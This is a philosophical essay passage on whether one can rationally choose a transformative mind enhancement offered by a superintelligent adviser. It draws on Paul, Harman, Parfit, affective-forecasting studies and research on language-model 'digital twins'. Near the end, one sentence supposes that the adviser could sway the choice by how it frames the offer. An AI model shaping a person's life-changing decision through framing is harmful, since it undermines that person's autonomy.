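In their surveys, Reuter and Messerli found that subjective value often played only a minor part in how people said they would decide. Becoming a vampire was the only case in which people based their choice mainly on discovery. Reuter and Messerli consider this evidence relevant because Paul makes a claim about what people in modern Western cultures actually care about.

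The calculation works only because the unknown consideration can count for at most a quarter of the total. Paul would deny that the woman is entitled to assume that limit, since parenthood might be so wonderful or so terrible that her partner's wishes hardly matter by comparison. Paul also says in later replies that objective values, such as moral ones, matter, and that people agonise over the cases those values fail to settle. Ana could avoid the problem if she wanted the enhancement mainly to cure diseases. But the adviser has told her that the life would be better for her, and it is hard to see how she could assess that without giving any weight to how the life would feel.

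### Similar experiences and skilled imagination

Other critics deny that parenthood is as unknowable as Paul believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several versions of this objection. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence about what it is like. Meena Krishnamurthy points to babysitting and even to raising a cat. Nathaniel Sharadin starts from facts that a prospective parent can know, such as that she will be short of sleep and money, and adds that many people already know how those feel. (Graduate students are his example.)

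Paul replies that Harman's experiences may have been so similar to parenthood that she already knew what it was like. If so, she had been transformed earlier, and having a child of her own would not have been transformative. This reply preserves Paul's definition but makes her argument apply to fewer people, because nobody can tell whether an experience is transformative for a given person without looking at that person's past experiences. According to Bykvist's review, Paul concedes at the end of her book that probably only some features of how an experience feels affect its value. A prospective parent might then need to know only what exhaustion, devotion and strong attachment are like, and she may already know all of these.

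Ana can use this method for parts of the adviser's forecast. She has gone short of sleep, although without the enhancement that would make two hours enough, and she has had a song stuck in her head, which may be a little like remembering every page. Nothing she has experienced is obviously similar to sharing memories with thirty-nine other people. The encyclopedia describes the same problem for people who gain or lose a sense, and presents these as the hardest cases for Paul's critics.

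Kind thinks imagination can go further than this. People use it all the time to judge things they have not experienced, such as how a sofa will look against newly painted walls. A hiker who knows other desert trails and has seen pictures of an oasis can combine the two and know what a walk to a particular oasis would be like, a process Kind calls imaginative scaffolding. Scaffolding also suggests a use for Lewis's reading of Mary that he did not intend. If knowing what an experience is like consists partly in being able to imagine it, then someone who acquires that ability without having the experience has also acquired the knowledge.

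Kind also questions the line between new kinds of experience and new instances of old ones. Every strawberry tastes slightly different, but Paul does not count eating the next one as transformative. Climbers say that Mount Everest changed their lives in ways they could not have understood beforehand. But an Everest climber has usually climbed other high mountains, used oxygen and ice axes, and pushed herself to her limits. Everest is a new kind of experience for her only if we define kinds so narrowly that each strawberry might count as one too. In the published version of *What Imagination Teaches* (2020), Kind concludes that imagination "comes in a close second" to experience as a way of learning what an experience is like, at least for people skilled at imagining.

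Arpaly, in *What is It Like to Have a Crappy Imagination*, thinks that the human imagination is very limited, especially when people try to imagine others' lives or their own future selves, and that they trust it even against good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of her examples. Hardly anyone has considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. And a depressed person's family may refuse to believe what he tells them because they cannot imagine feeling that way. The family could in principle learn better, so Arpaly does not think that experience gives people a special kind of knowledge. But if Arpaly is right, Ana should be wary of any horror or delight she feels when she pictures the forty minds.

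Paul agrees that people can train their imaginations and that films and novels teach them something. She doubts that this is enough, and invites anyone who disagrees to tell a Vietnam veteran that they know what the war was like because they have seen a graphic film about it. Villiger cites some contrary evidence, a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This finding makes transformative experiences look less special, but it would not reassure Ana much if people predict both poorly.

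### The mystery box

The objection that matters most for the offer is that, although Ana cannot know what the enhanced life is like, she does not need to. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa 2015) describes a funfair attraction that gives each customer a very rare experience. The paper calls it the Mystery Closet, but we will use the encyclopedia's version, a mystery box. It is free, and the thousands of people who have tried it all say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what the experience is like, but she has excellent evidence that she would be glad to have it.

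Their argument depends on separating what an experience is like from how valuable it is. If Mary has a sweet tooth and her guard prefers salty food, the same taste can have a different value for each of them. People often know the value of an experience they have never had. Someone who has never been tortured can still rationally refuse to undergo it for a couple of dollars. Nobody knows what it is like to be a dog, but anyone can see that a dog racing around a beach with its tail wagging is having a good time. Bykvist similarly argues that to know you would value being a vampire, you need to know that you would like it, which you could learn without knowing what being one is like.

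Reports are rarely unanimous, so suppose that 95% of those who open the box rate the experience at +10 and the other 5% rate it at −40. Declining is worth 0. The expected value of opening the box is then

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−40) = 9.5 − 2 = +7.5.

If Ana wants to maximise expected value, she should open the box. She should decline only if the bad experience would be worse than −190. This calculation doesn't depend on what is in the box. A person who always avoids the worst possible outcome would still decline, because −40 is worse than 0, but she would do so because of her attitude to risk.

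Dougherty and colleagues think Paul's examples seem more troubling than this because they combine two kinds of ignorance. Mary does not know what seeing red is like, and she does not know whether it will delight or terrify her. The second kind is ordinary, like a walker's uncertainty about whether it will rain, and expected value was designed to deal with it.

Ana does need to know how good a +10 is. Paul's complaint about the word "delicious" also applies to bare numbers, which do not convey how intense an experience is unless Ana can connect them with something she knows. Customers could help by making comparisons, such as saying they would give up a week's holiday to open the box again. Such reports can still be hard to combine. Dougherty and colleagues describe Mary trying to decide about durian when a guidebook says that many people consider it a delicacy, a pen pal calls it the king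 of fruits, and her guards say it is no big deal. They see this as a general problem with messy evidence, and borrow another philosopher's example to show that it does not depend on new experiences. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is quite unclear how confident anyone should be that the next item will be toothpaste.

Paul accepts that it can be rational to rely on other people's ratings in a case like the mystery box. But she objects that ratings are a weaker guide to major life experiences, because people's responses to those vary so much. She also objects that someone who relies on ratings has not chosen on the basis of what the experience is like.

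### When the average does not apply

The philosopher Sarah Moss raises a worry that makes the first of these objections more precise. The encyclopedia explains it with childbirth. Suppose that half of the women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one does not know that she has a 50% chance of a miraculous experience, because the figure for her group is 10%. Moss calls such a group an alternative reference class. On her view, even a woman who is unsure whether she will have an epidural lacks this knowledge, because she cannot rule out that she belongs to that group.

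The same thing could happen with the box. Imagine 1,000 people have opened it, and 950 reported +10 while 50 reported −40. Forty of the 1,000 get migraines, and thirty of those had the bad experience. For people with migraines, the expected value of opening the box is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−40) = −27.5. For everyone else it is about +9. Ana gets migraines, so she should decline. The 95% figure is accurate for customers as a whole, but she would be wrong to treat it as her own chance of a good experience.

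Ana can at least check whether she gets migraines. If the dividing trait were some feature of the brain that nobody had identified, she could not know whether the 95% applied to her, but she could still choose rationally. If she has no reason to think she is unusual, she can treat herself as a typical customer with a 4% chance of having the trait, and the expected value is +7.5 as before. The calculation favors leaving the box closed only if she puts that chance above about 25%. So Moss's worry seems to be more of a problem for Ana's claim to know the odds than for her decision. It becomes more serious if she has some reason to think she is unusual but cannot say how strong that reason is.

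Paul raises a related doubt about surveys of parents. She suspects that more data would go only so far, because a person may need to have the experience before she can know which group she belongs to. A superintelligent adviser might be able to do better by studying Ana's brain and giving her a forecast for herself alone. She would then be relying on the adviser to say which group she is in as well as how that group fares. (If nobody has yet had the enhancement, there are no earlier customers to ask, which is a separate difficulty.)

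### Choosing as oneself

Paul mentions two ways someone could learn the value of a new experience without having it, and sets both aside as unavailable to ordinary people. If Mary had a complete brain science, she might be able to predict which feelings and desires seeing red would cause in her. And if you had a perfect physical duplicate who became a parent, the duplicate could tell you what value to put on parenthood, though you still wouldn't know what it was like. Ana might have access to something similar, because an adviser that can redesign her mind might also be able to work out in detail how the redesigned mind would respond, and report a value to her.

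In her 2019 replies, Paul grants that expert advice can fill the gap in the calculation, but says it cannot fill the gap in understanding. You can tell a man blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour after an operation, and he will still not know what green looks like. She thinks this matters because such choices involve giving things up. The man may lose some of his skill at getting around by sound and touch, and knowing what sight was like would help him understand why the loss was worth bearing. Similarly, Ana knows what an evening with her sister is like, but she has only a number for the life that might replace it.

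Paul's example of choosing by numbers alone is Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one because, according to the data, she would be better off without one. Paul finds this bizarre and thinks Sally has given up her autonomy to be rational. Bykvist disagrees, arguing that if Sally wanted a child because she expected it to make her happy, she is using good evidence to pursue her own goal. She would lose control of her life only if she let a social scientist make the decision for her.

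Dougherty and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing two ways a choice can be first-personal. The chooser may imagine the outcome from the inside, or she may aim to satisfy her own desires. They think only the second matters for authenticity, and a person can do it by relying on other people's testimony. On Villiger's reading, Paul also requires the chooser to imagine the outcome, so even someone who miraculously knew its exact value would not choose authentically unless she had imagined it from the inside.

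That requirement seems too strong for a funfair box, where few people would say Ana had betrayed herself by trusting the other customers. It is more plausible for the enhancement, which would replace most of what she now cares about and would be rated by a later Ana whose preferences may differ from her current ones. A forecast she has good reason to trust could give her most of what she needs if she only wants to be happier. If she also wants to understand what she would be giving up those evenings for, she cannot learn that from the forecast, and Paul and her critics disagree about whether she could still make the choice as herself.

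## Learning from those who have had the experience, and choosing when nobody has

If Ana cannot imagine the enhanced life accurately, she could ask someone who already leads it. Psychologists have tested this method on much smaller matters, and it works better than most people expect.

### Asking someone who has been there

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson study affective forecasting, or how people predict their own future feelings. People tend to expect a bad test result, a disability or a missed promotion to make them unhappier than it does, and they expect too much happiness from winning a prize, starting a romance or taking revenge. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, Gilbert mainly blames imagination, because people picture the wrong details and expect their feelings to last longer than they do. Attempts to train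 people out of these errors have mostly failed.

In 2009 Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues published a study in *Science* that tried leaving imagination out. Thirty-three female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Beforehand, some of them read the man's profile and saw his photograph. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each woman predicted her own enjoyment and rated it afterwards. Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009) reports that the errors were 49% smaller among the women who had seen only the stranger's rating. (The study's abstract, which Bownds (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, reproduces, counts 25 women. The other eight were probably those who dated first and supplied the ratings.)

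In another experiment, 88 students wrote a story, which they thought a peer would use to sort them into one of three personality types. All of them received the least flattering type. Some had read descriptions of the types before predicting how this would feel, while others knew only how one earlier student had felt. The errors of those who knew only the earlier student's reaction were 63% smaller. Few people believe that relying on someone else's reaction works. Even after the speed dates, 84% of the women thought a profile and photograph would help them more next time than another person's reaction.

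The dating study may exaggerate the accuracy of predictions based on a stranger's rating. Before each date, the researchers gave the woman whatever information she had not yet seen, so that all the women knew the same things. Each woman therefore knew the stranger's rating when she gave her own, and may have drifted towards it. The sample was also small, and a five-minute date is very different from having a new mind.

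Gilbert and his colleagues say that asking someone who has had an experience predicts your own reaction better than imagining it does when people differ little from one another and imagination is badly wrong, and worse when the opposite is true. If two passengers' ratings of the same cruise typically differ by 10 points and Ana's imagination typically misses by 20, she should ask a passenger. If passengers differ by 30 points, she should trust her imagination. The researchers suspect that people are more alike than they think, since almost everyone prefers warmth to cold and friends to enemies. In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert said that an alien who knew one human's likes and dislikes would know a great deal about the species. But the alien might learn very little about forty minds that share their memories, and Ana can't assume that what pleases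 one of them would please her.

### What disabled people's ratings measure

Disability is the best-known case in which people who have had an experience contradict those who imagine it. Many disabled people rate their lives much higher than outsiders expect. Peter Ubel and colleagues, as described by Walsh and Ayton (2009), found that people misjudged life with a health condition less after exercises that drew their attention to adaptation. Ubel's team concluded that people make this error because they do not foresee how much they would adapt.

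It is less clear what the ratings measure. Suppose Tom rated his life at 8 out of 10 before an accident paralysed his legs, and rates it at 7 two years later. He may feel nearly as good as before. Or he may mean something different by a 7, if he now compares himself with patients he met in hospital instead of his old climbing partners. Or he may have stopped wanting to climb, and really be satisfied with a life he would once have thought much worse. Some people would discount his rating for that reason, though hardly anyone discounts a new father's contentment because he no longer wants to go out every night. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that those who discount testimony like Tom's tend to assume from the start that disability is bad.

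Researchers can test whether a person's rating scale has changed by asking about trade-offs. If Tom would give up five years of life to walk again, his rating of 7 leaves something out, although his answer also depends on how well he remembers walking.

If an enhanced woman rated her life at 9, Ana likewise could not tell from the number alone whether the woman felt wonderful, used the scale differently or had stopped wanting what Ana wants. The research on adaptation still adds to Arpaly's reasons for distrusting any horror or delight Ana feels about the forty minds, since people adapt to good changes as well as bad ones.

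### Can a machine stand in for the witness?

A language model learns from a huge number of people's accounts of their lives, so it might offer Ana the experience of many strangers instead of just the one on the cruise boat. To be useful, it would also have to work out which of those accounts apply to her.

Much of the recent research on this starts from a 2024 study of about a thousand people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and did so again two weeks later. The original version reported an accuracy of 85%, on a scale that counts people's agreement with their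 own earlier answers as 100%. The team has since rerun the simulations on a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, with these results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey:

| Method of prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Model given age, sex, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
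| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

On the scale used in 2024, the interview now scores 69.4 / 79.5, or 87%, but giving the most common answer every time would score 75% without knowing anything about the people. Measured from that baseline, the model with the most information covered about two thirds of the distance to the person's own consistency. Its answers therefore captured real information about individuals, but this did not extend to how they behaved with money at stake. In five economic games, such as dividing a sum with another player, the same simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone.

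Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results with new questions. They built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model the person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies in which people and their twins answered the same questions, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match, while models given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers averaged 0.20, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence.

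Accuracy can look good even when correlation is this weak. If nearly everyone answers 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale, a twin that always answers 5 will rarely be far wrong, but it cannot identify the people who answer 6. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern in personality questionnaires, where many models with low average error gave answers close to the population norm. Park and colleagues checked for this in their revised study. Their best-informed simulations matched the real person 73% of the time and a generic simulation only 64% of the time, so they were not just describing an average American. The newer model may explain part of the difference from Peng's result. The questions may too, because Peng and colleagues chose many that were unlike anything the twins had been given.

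Models are much better at predicting typical reactions. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of emotional words and pictures often correlated with human ratings at 0.9 or higher, though they varied less than people's. *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* reports similar success with videos and images. Such predictions would help Ana only if her reactions were typical.

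The most encouraging result on predicting individuals' judgments comes from a study of taste in photographs. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026), 30 people in their twenties each rated 300 images. An AI system interviewed each person, studied their ratings of 255 images and predicted the other 45. Its predictions were more accurate than those of other participants who had studied the same material, and its errors were smaller than the differences between a person's own ratings on two occasions. So a machine can sometimes predict what someone thinks now better than the person's own later answer does. But the system relied on many of each person's own ratings, and nobody can give an adviser a comparable set of ratings for enhanced lives.

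Two studies of life satisfaction come closer to what Ana wants to know. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues gave four models descriptions of 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked how satisfied each person was with life, on a ten-point scale. The models missed by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, while a simple regression fitted to other respondents' actual ratings missed by 1.37. The models did worst with people who were very dissatisfied, and their errors were larger in countries that supply little of the models' training text. Adding research findings from such countries improved the predictions considerably but did not close the gap.

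The same researchers also tested what models do when no real evidence exists. They gave the models made-up research findings about a pair of absurd variables, such as listening to unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion, one of which supposedly raised life satisfaction and the other lowered it. They then asked about five situations whose wording lay between the two. For three of the four models, the predictions changed gradually from one end to the other, and the slope reversed when the researchers swapped the findings. Guessing that something in between has an effect in between is reasonable when there is no other evidence. But if a model treated velling this way, its forecast for Ana would be based on the words nearest to "velling", and she could not know whether the activity itself was anything like what those words describe.

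Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, repeated the exercise with six newer models and 93,901 people. Within income groups, the predictions were between 24% and 60% less spread out than people's real answers, although they broadly matched the pattern of greater variation in poorer groups than in richer ones. Regressions also narrowed the spread, as one would expect from any method that gives a single best guess, because the safest guess about an uncertain answer lies near the middle. Ana cares a great deal about the unlikely outcomes at either end, which is another reason for her to want a probability forecast.

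These studies all predict what people think about familiar things. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cautions that success on existing data does not show that digital twins would work for new concepts or future interventions. A superintelligence could do far better, and the failures of current models are not evidence against that. But those failures do suggest that a machine that learns about feelings from human reports will be least reliable where there are fewest reports.

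### When there are no witnesses

The first person to receive the enhancement has nobody to ask. Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, draw on Paul's work to argue that such a person may be unable to choose it rationally. Their argument has three premises:

1. A choice is rational only if the chooser takes into account enough substantial information.
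2. Nobody can get enough substantial information about a transformative experience before choosing to have it.
3. Some human enhancements are transformative experiences or lead to them.

They conclude that it can be impossible in principle to decide rationally to enhance oneself. A decision is rational in their sense if it chooses the option with the highest expected value, judged by the person's own values. They leave open whether an enhancement might be good for society. Their conclusion would not apply to most enhancements, but it might apply to drastic ones, such as a huge increase in intelligence, empathy for all of humanity as strong as one's empathy for close friends, or joining a hive mind.

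To explain what counts as enough information, they describe a game show. A contestant who wants to win as much money as possible must choose between an orange, fluffy box that makes a vague noise and a purple, shiny one that makes a loud noise. She has plenty of information, but none of it is about money. If the host tells her that purple boxes always contain the larger prize, she can choose rationally.

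Lyreskog and McKeown contrast going to space with having a mind that no human has had. Many astronauts say that seeing the Earth from space changed what they valued, often by making them feel protective of the planet and connected to everyone on it. The effect is not always welcome. Buzz Aldrin came back from the Moon to find "no project worth pouring myself into", and struggled with alcoholism for many years. Someone thinking of becoming an astronaut can now read these accounts. No human has ever had an IQ of 500, so a person considering that enhancement has no such accounts to read, just as people had none before the first spaceflights.

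This contrast is a problem for their second premise. They hold that reports reduce an astronaut's uncertainty but leave the experience itself out of reach. If a choice can't be rational while the experience is out of reach, then today's astronauts can't choose any more rationally than the first ones could, and it shouldn't matter that nobody has had an IQ of 500. If the reports do make the astronauts' choice more rational, then people can learn something useful about a transformative experience in advance. The game show supports the second view because, as with the mystery box, the contestant can choose well without knowing what either box is like inside. So the argument seems strongest where there are no reports, and it should weaken as they come in. In the offer, the adviser plays the host's role, and a forecast Ana had good reason to trust would give her the kind of information the contestant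 received.

Paul's argument counted against declining as much as accepting. Lyreskog and McKeown think a person can rationally stay as she is, because she knows her present life and how she feels about it. They allow that someone might argue otherwise, but say this would need to be shown. On their own account of rationality, it doesn't look hard to show. If Ana's present life is worth 50 and she can't assign a value to the enhanced one, she can't tell which is higher. She could decline because 50 is good enough for her, but then she is no longer looking for the highest expected value, and someone else could stop looking for it in order to accept.

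Like Paul, Lyreskog and McKeown accept that such a choice can be rational for someone who mainly wants to explore unfamiliar states of mind, or to change for its own sake. They add that advocates of enhancement rarely give such reasons. The adviser doesn't give Ana these reasons either, since it promises her a better life rather than an interesting one.

Lyreskog and McKeown do not call for a ban on enhancement. They see no reason to treat it differently from having children or flying to the Moon, which people are free to do, unless it would cause other substantial harm. They would like a network of people to help with the decision, like the groups that support new parents and people with dementia. But a parents' group is useful largely because some of its members already have children, and nobody in a group for the first enhanced person would already have been enhanced.

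### Agar and Bostrom on what enhancement would be worth

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people already know enough to refuse the most drastic enhancements. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, explains that Agar supports moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or near what is now possible for humans, and rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond that range. Agar's markers for the human limit include Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and Jeanne Calment's 122-year lifespan.

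As Lyreskog and McKeown summarise him, Agar argues that experiences mean less to us the further they lie outside the normal human range, because we are less able to engage with them. A radically enhanced life might be good for the being who lives it without being good for the human who chose it. It could also cut that being off from ordinary human company. Suppose Ana and her sister play piano duets on Sundays, not very well. An enhanced Ana might hear every wrong note and anticipate every joke, and she would no longer enjoy those Sundays with her sister, even if she had much finer music elsewhere.

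Bostrom expects people to gain much more than they lose. He and Rebecca Roache called longer lives "a wonderful opportunity to experience, learn, and achieve many things". In an essay on why he would like to become posthuman, he claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good, and he describes someone who gradually becomes posthuman. She first notices that she is healthier and thinks more clearly. By her 170th birthday, she is inventing kinds of art that depend on her new abilities. Most people would welcome the early improvements, and it is hard to say when they should stop wanting more.

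Bostrom's case is strongest for those early improvements. He has also suggested that an enhanced mind might be as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a beetle's, and if the gap is that wide, he can say little about what such a life would contain. Agar faces the same difficulty, because he too is predicting what lives would be like that nobody has led. The evidence from ordinary experience is mixed. Professional musicians often still enjoy singing with their children, but few adults would want to spend every day on the games they loved at five.

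Early adopters could settle some of this by reporting whether they still enjoyed their sisters' company. Their reports wouldn't resolve Agar's other claim, that a life can be good for the person Ana becomes without being good for Ana, because the answer depends on whose standard applies. Lyreskog and McKeown object that people's values differ, and that someone might value a step into the unknown more than anything Agar wants to protect, though they add that wanting to take that step does not make it rational.

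### Small steps and early adopters

Blackford favours an incremental approach even for people who are sympathetic to radical enhancement. He thinks people probably have to choose by their present values, but he points out that those values usually include some openness to change. That openness is often enough for ordinary life-changing decisions, but he doubts that it is enough for a change as dramatic and unprecedented as radical enhancement.

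Ana could let other people go first. Suppose her present life is worth 50, and the enhanced life will turn out to be worth either 100 or 0, with even odds and the same result for everyone. Accepting today has an expected value of 50, the same as declining for good. If she waits for reports that are always right, she can accept after good news and decline after bad news, which is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75.

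If the reports are right only 80% of the time, good news leaves her with an 80% chance of a life worth 100, and waiting is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65. The value of waiting is a better reason to decline today than familiarity with her present life. She can still accept next year if she declines now, but she can't undo accepting.

Now suppose that the enhancement makes people content with whatever life they have. Every early adopter would then praise it, whether it was worth 100 or 0 by Ana's standard. She would learn nothing from their praise, so waiting would be worth 50 again. Early adopters' reports are therefore useful only if they would have complained about a bad result, and the more an enhancement changes what people want, the harder it is to be sure of that.

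Small steps help with this. A man with a slightly better memory still has most of his old tastes and worries, and he resembles Ana about as closely as the strangers in the 2009 study resembled the women who relied on them. If the step is reversible, some people will go back, and they can judge the change with their old values restored, if they still remember what it was like. Ana's unenhanced friends can also see whether adopters who once loved their families still visit them, though they will not learn how the new life feels.

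The first volunteers would probably be unusual. If they love the unknown, as Lyreskog and McKeown's explorers do, their enthusiasm may be a poor guide for someone who mostly wants to keep her life as it is. An early step can also mislead people about later ones. Two people might find sharing memories for an hour unbearable even if forty people who shared them all the time would not, much as a month of violin lessons gives a poor idea of what it is like to play well.

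A series of steps may have no good witnesses even if each step does. Suppose each step replaces 2% of what Ana cares about. Before each one, she can consult a person who has taken it and shares 98% of her current concerns. After fifty steps, only 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of her original concerns are left. She could follow good advice at every step and still become someone whose opinion she would hardly have thought to ask for at the start.

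## By whose standard the outcome is good

Suppose Ana has settled every factual doubt about the enhancement and even knows what the new life would be like. She would still dislike that life now and love it afterwards, which is the problem raised by the preview that left her calm but indifferent to her sister. Even a perfectly accurate forecast can't settle whether she should judge the new life by her present standard or her later one.

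### Becoming someone who disagrees

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to lose his ideals as he ages. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. She promises not to revoke it even if he asks her to. In a later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he tells her that if he loses his ideals, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". Years later he has lost them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

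Normally, a person who has received a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit thought the wife should still keep her promise, because the man now asking her to break it is not, in the sense that matters, the man she promised. He held that the ties between a person and his later self, such as shared memories and ideals, are a matter of degree, whereas most people believe that any future person must be either them or someone else.

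The young Russian predicted his own future correctly, but he and his older self still disagree about what should happen to the land. Ana could end up in the same position. If her sister could reverse the enhancement, Ana might make her promise to do so if Ana ever stopped caring about her. The enhanced Ana would then beg her sister not to, without being mistaken about any fact.

If the later Ana is a different person in Parfit's sense, that would support Agar's claim that her life could be good for her without being good for the present Ana. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar objection by Rebecca Chan to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because believers may gain infinite happiness. Chan argues that if faith would turn an unbeliever into someone else, that happiness would not be his. But people's judgments about when someone has become a different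 person may depend on whether they welcome the change. In studies the encyclopedia cites, people treated changes to moral character and personality as the most drastic, and unwanted changes as more drastic than welcome ones. Ana may feel that she would cease to exist partly because she dislikes what would replace her.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit called choices like this "big decisions". They are irrevocable and, in Paul's terms, personally transformative. One of her examples is a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became as boring as his friends, and was happy. She thought that theories of rational choice could not determine whether such a person chose well, because their standard is the chooser's preferences, and his changed after he had the child.

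Chang (2015) disagrees in *Transformative Choices*, arguing that a choice can still be rational because of the value of the options, even if one of them will change the chooser. That seems right, but Ana would still need to know what makes one option more valuable for her than the other.

### The preferences Ana has now

Standard decision theory uses only the preferences a person has when she decides, as Villiger notes. This approach has more than convenience in its favor. *Choosing to be changed* describes Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering work in a Syrian hospital. She can't know what the work will be like or how it will change her, but she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and this gives her a good reason to go, whatever she becomes. Ana could likewise reason that caring about her sister gives her a reason not to become indifferent to her, however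 pleasant the indifference would be.

People can choose a life based on preferences they later lose. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a high-speed theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would enjoy the trip enormously now but probably won't at ninety. His liking roller coasters today would be an odd reason to buy it. If Ana has fifty years left, she will live nearly all of them with different tastes from those she has now.

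*A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* replies on behalf of the view that a person has a reason to do something only if it serves a desire she has now. The title refers to Thomas Nagel's example of a person who briefly wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow, a desire Nagel thought it would be irrational to act on. The paper argues that the view can still account for prudence. Erik, for instance, presumably wants now to be comfortable at ninety, which gives him a reason to keep his £50.

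But on this view, Erik's old age matters only because he happens to care about it today. If Ana doesn't care about the woman she would become, that woman's delight does not matter. Parfit objected that future reasons have authority now. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer thinks Parfit was partly right, because future reasons sometimes have that authority.

It is also unclear when a frustrated desire would harm Ana. She now wants never to be indifferent to her sister, but once she is indifferent, she will no longer have that desire. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* counts cases like this, in which a desire and its object occur at different times, as unclear. I would not conclude that the loss is harmless, since the same reasoning would excuse anyone who destroyed a person's attachments so thoroughly that the person no longer wanted them.

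### Being glad afterwards

The later Ana will have to live the life, so perhaps her opinion should decide. People often reason this way. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should.

This reasoning clearly fails in some cases. Harman imagines a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices while feeling happy with them and glad she had taken it. She would not take the drug, because her gladness would be unreasonable. What is more surprising is that reasonable gladness can mislead too. A fourteen-year-old considering having a baby can predict that she will love the child and never wish it away. Harman thinks this later preference would be entirely reasonable, but that the girl should still wait until she is older. (She makes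 the same argument about parents who decline a cochlear implant for a deaf baby and later love the deaf adult their child has become. She admits that this example is controversial.)

If the girl waits, she will probably be glad of that too, because she will love a different child. Ana might also be glad either way, because she would love her new life in one case and would have kept her sister in the other. She can't settle the matter by asking which choice would make her gladder. Harman describes a mother of four who can barely support her family and knows that a fifth child would leave them all worse off. She would be gladder of having the fifth child than of having stopped at four, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence does.

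Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you will be in no worse a position to know or judge things then, you should have that preference now. The equivalent principle for beliefs is more plausible because the standard for beliefs is always truth, which doesn't change, so a later self who knows at least as much can serve as an expert. But what you can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom you love and what kind of person you are, and these change. So even if Ana should accept all her later self's factual beliefs, it doesn't follow that she should share her later self's preferences.

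Harman still counts later gladness as evidence, because usually a person will be glad she did something for the same reason that she should do it, namely that it turned out better. The evidence loses its force if the gladness would

- be unreasonable,
- rest on misleading evidence,
- come from love for someone, or
- come from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have been.

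The last of these is a problem for Ana even if the enhancement works perfectly, because once she thinks in ways nobody now can, she may be unable to identify with the woman who spent her Sundays playing duets badly. Of Harman's own examples, joining the Army Reserves is the closest to Ana's offer. Harman doesn't mind being lazy and likes challenging authority, but she knows that the army would make her tougher and more respectful and that she would come to value this. She does not think this shows that she should join.

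Brainwashing is the extreme case because, like the enhancement that leaves people content with any life, it produces approval whatever the result. A milder case arises in public policy, where some people judge a nudge (a small change in how choices are presented) by whether those it influenced approve of it. Pettigrew discusses an objection by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that people may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) argues that "you'll be glad I did it" has limits as a justification for decisions that may change who another person becomes. This is relevant to parents who would enhance their children, and to an adviser that could influence Ana's choice by how it describes the offer.

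But Ana can't dismiss every approval that a change has produced. Someone who learns to read is glad she did, though she would have cared much less about reading if she had never learned. Her approval, like the early adopters' reports, counts only if she would have complained about a bad result.

### Giving each self a share

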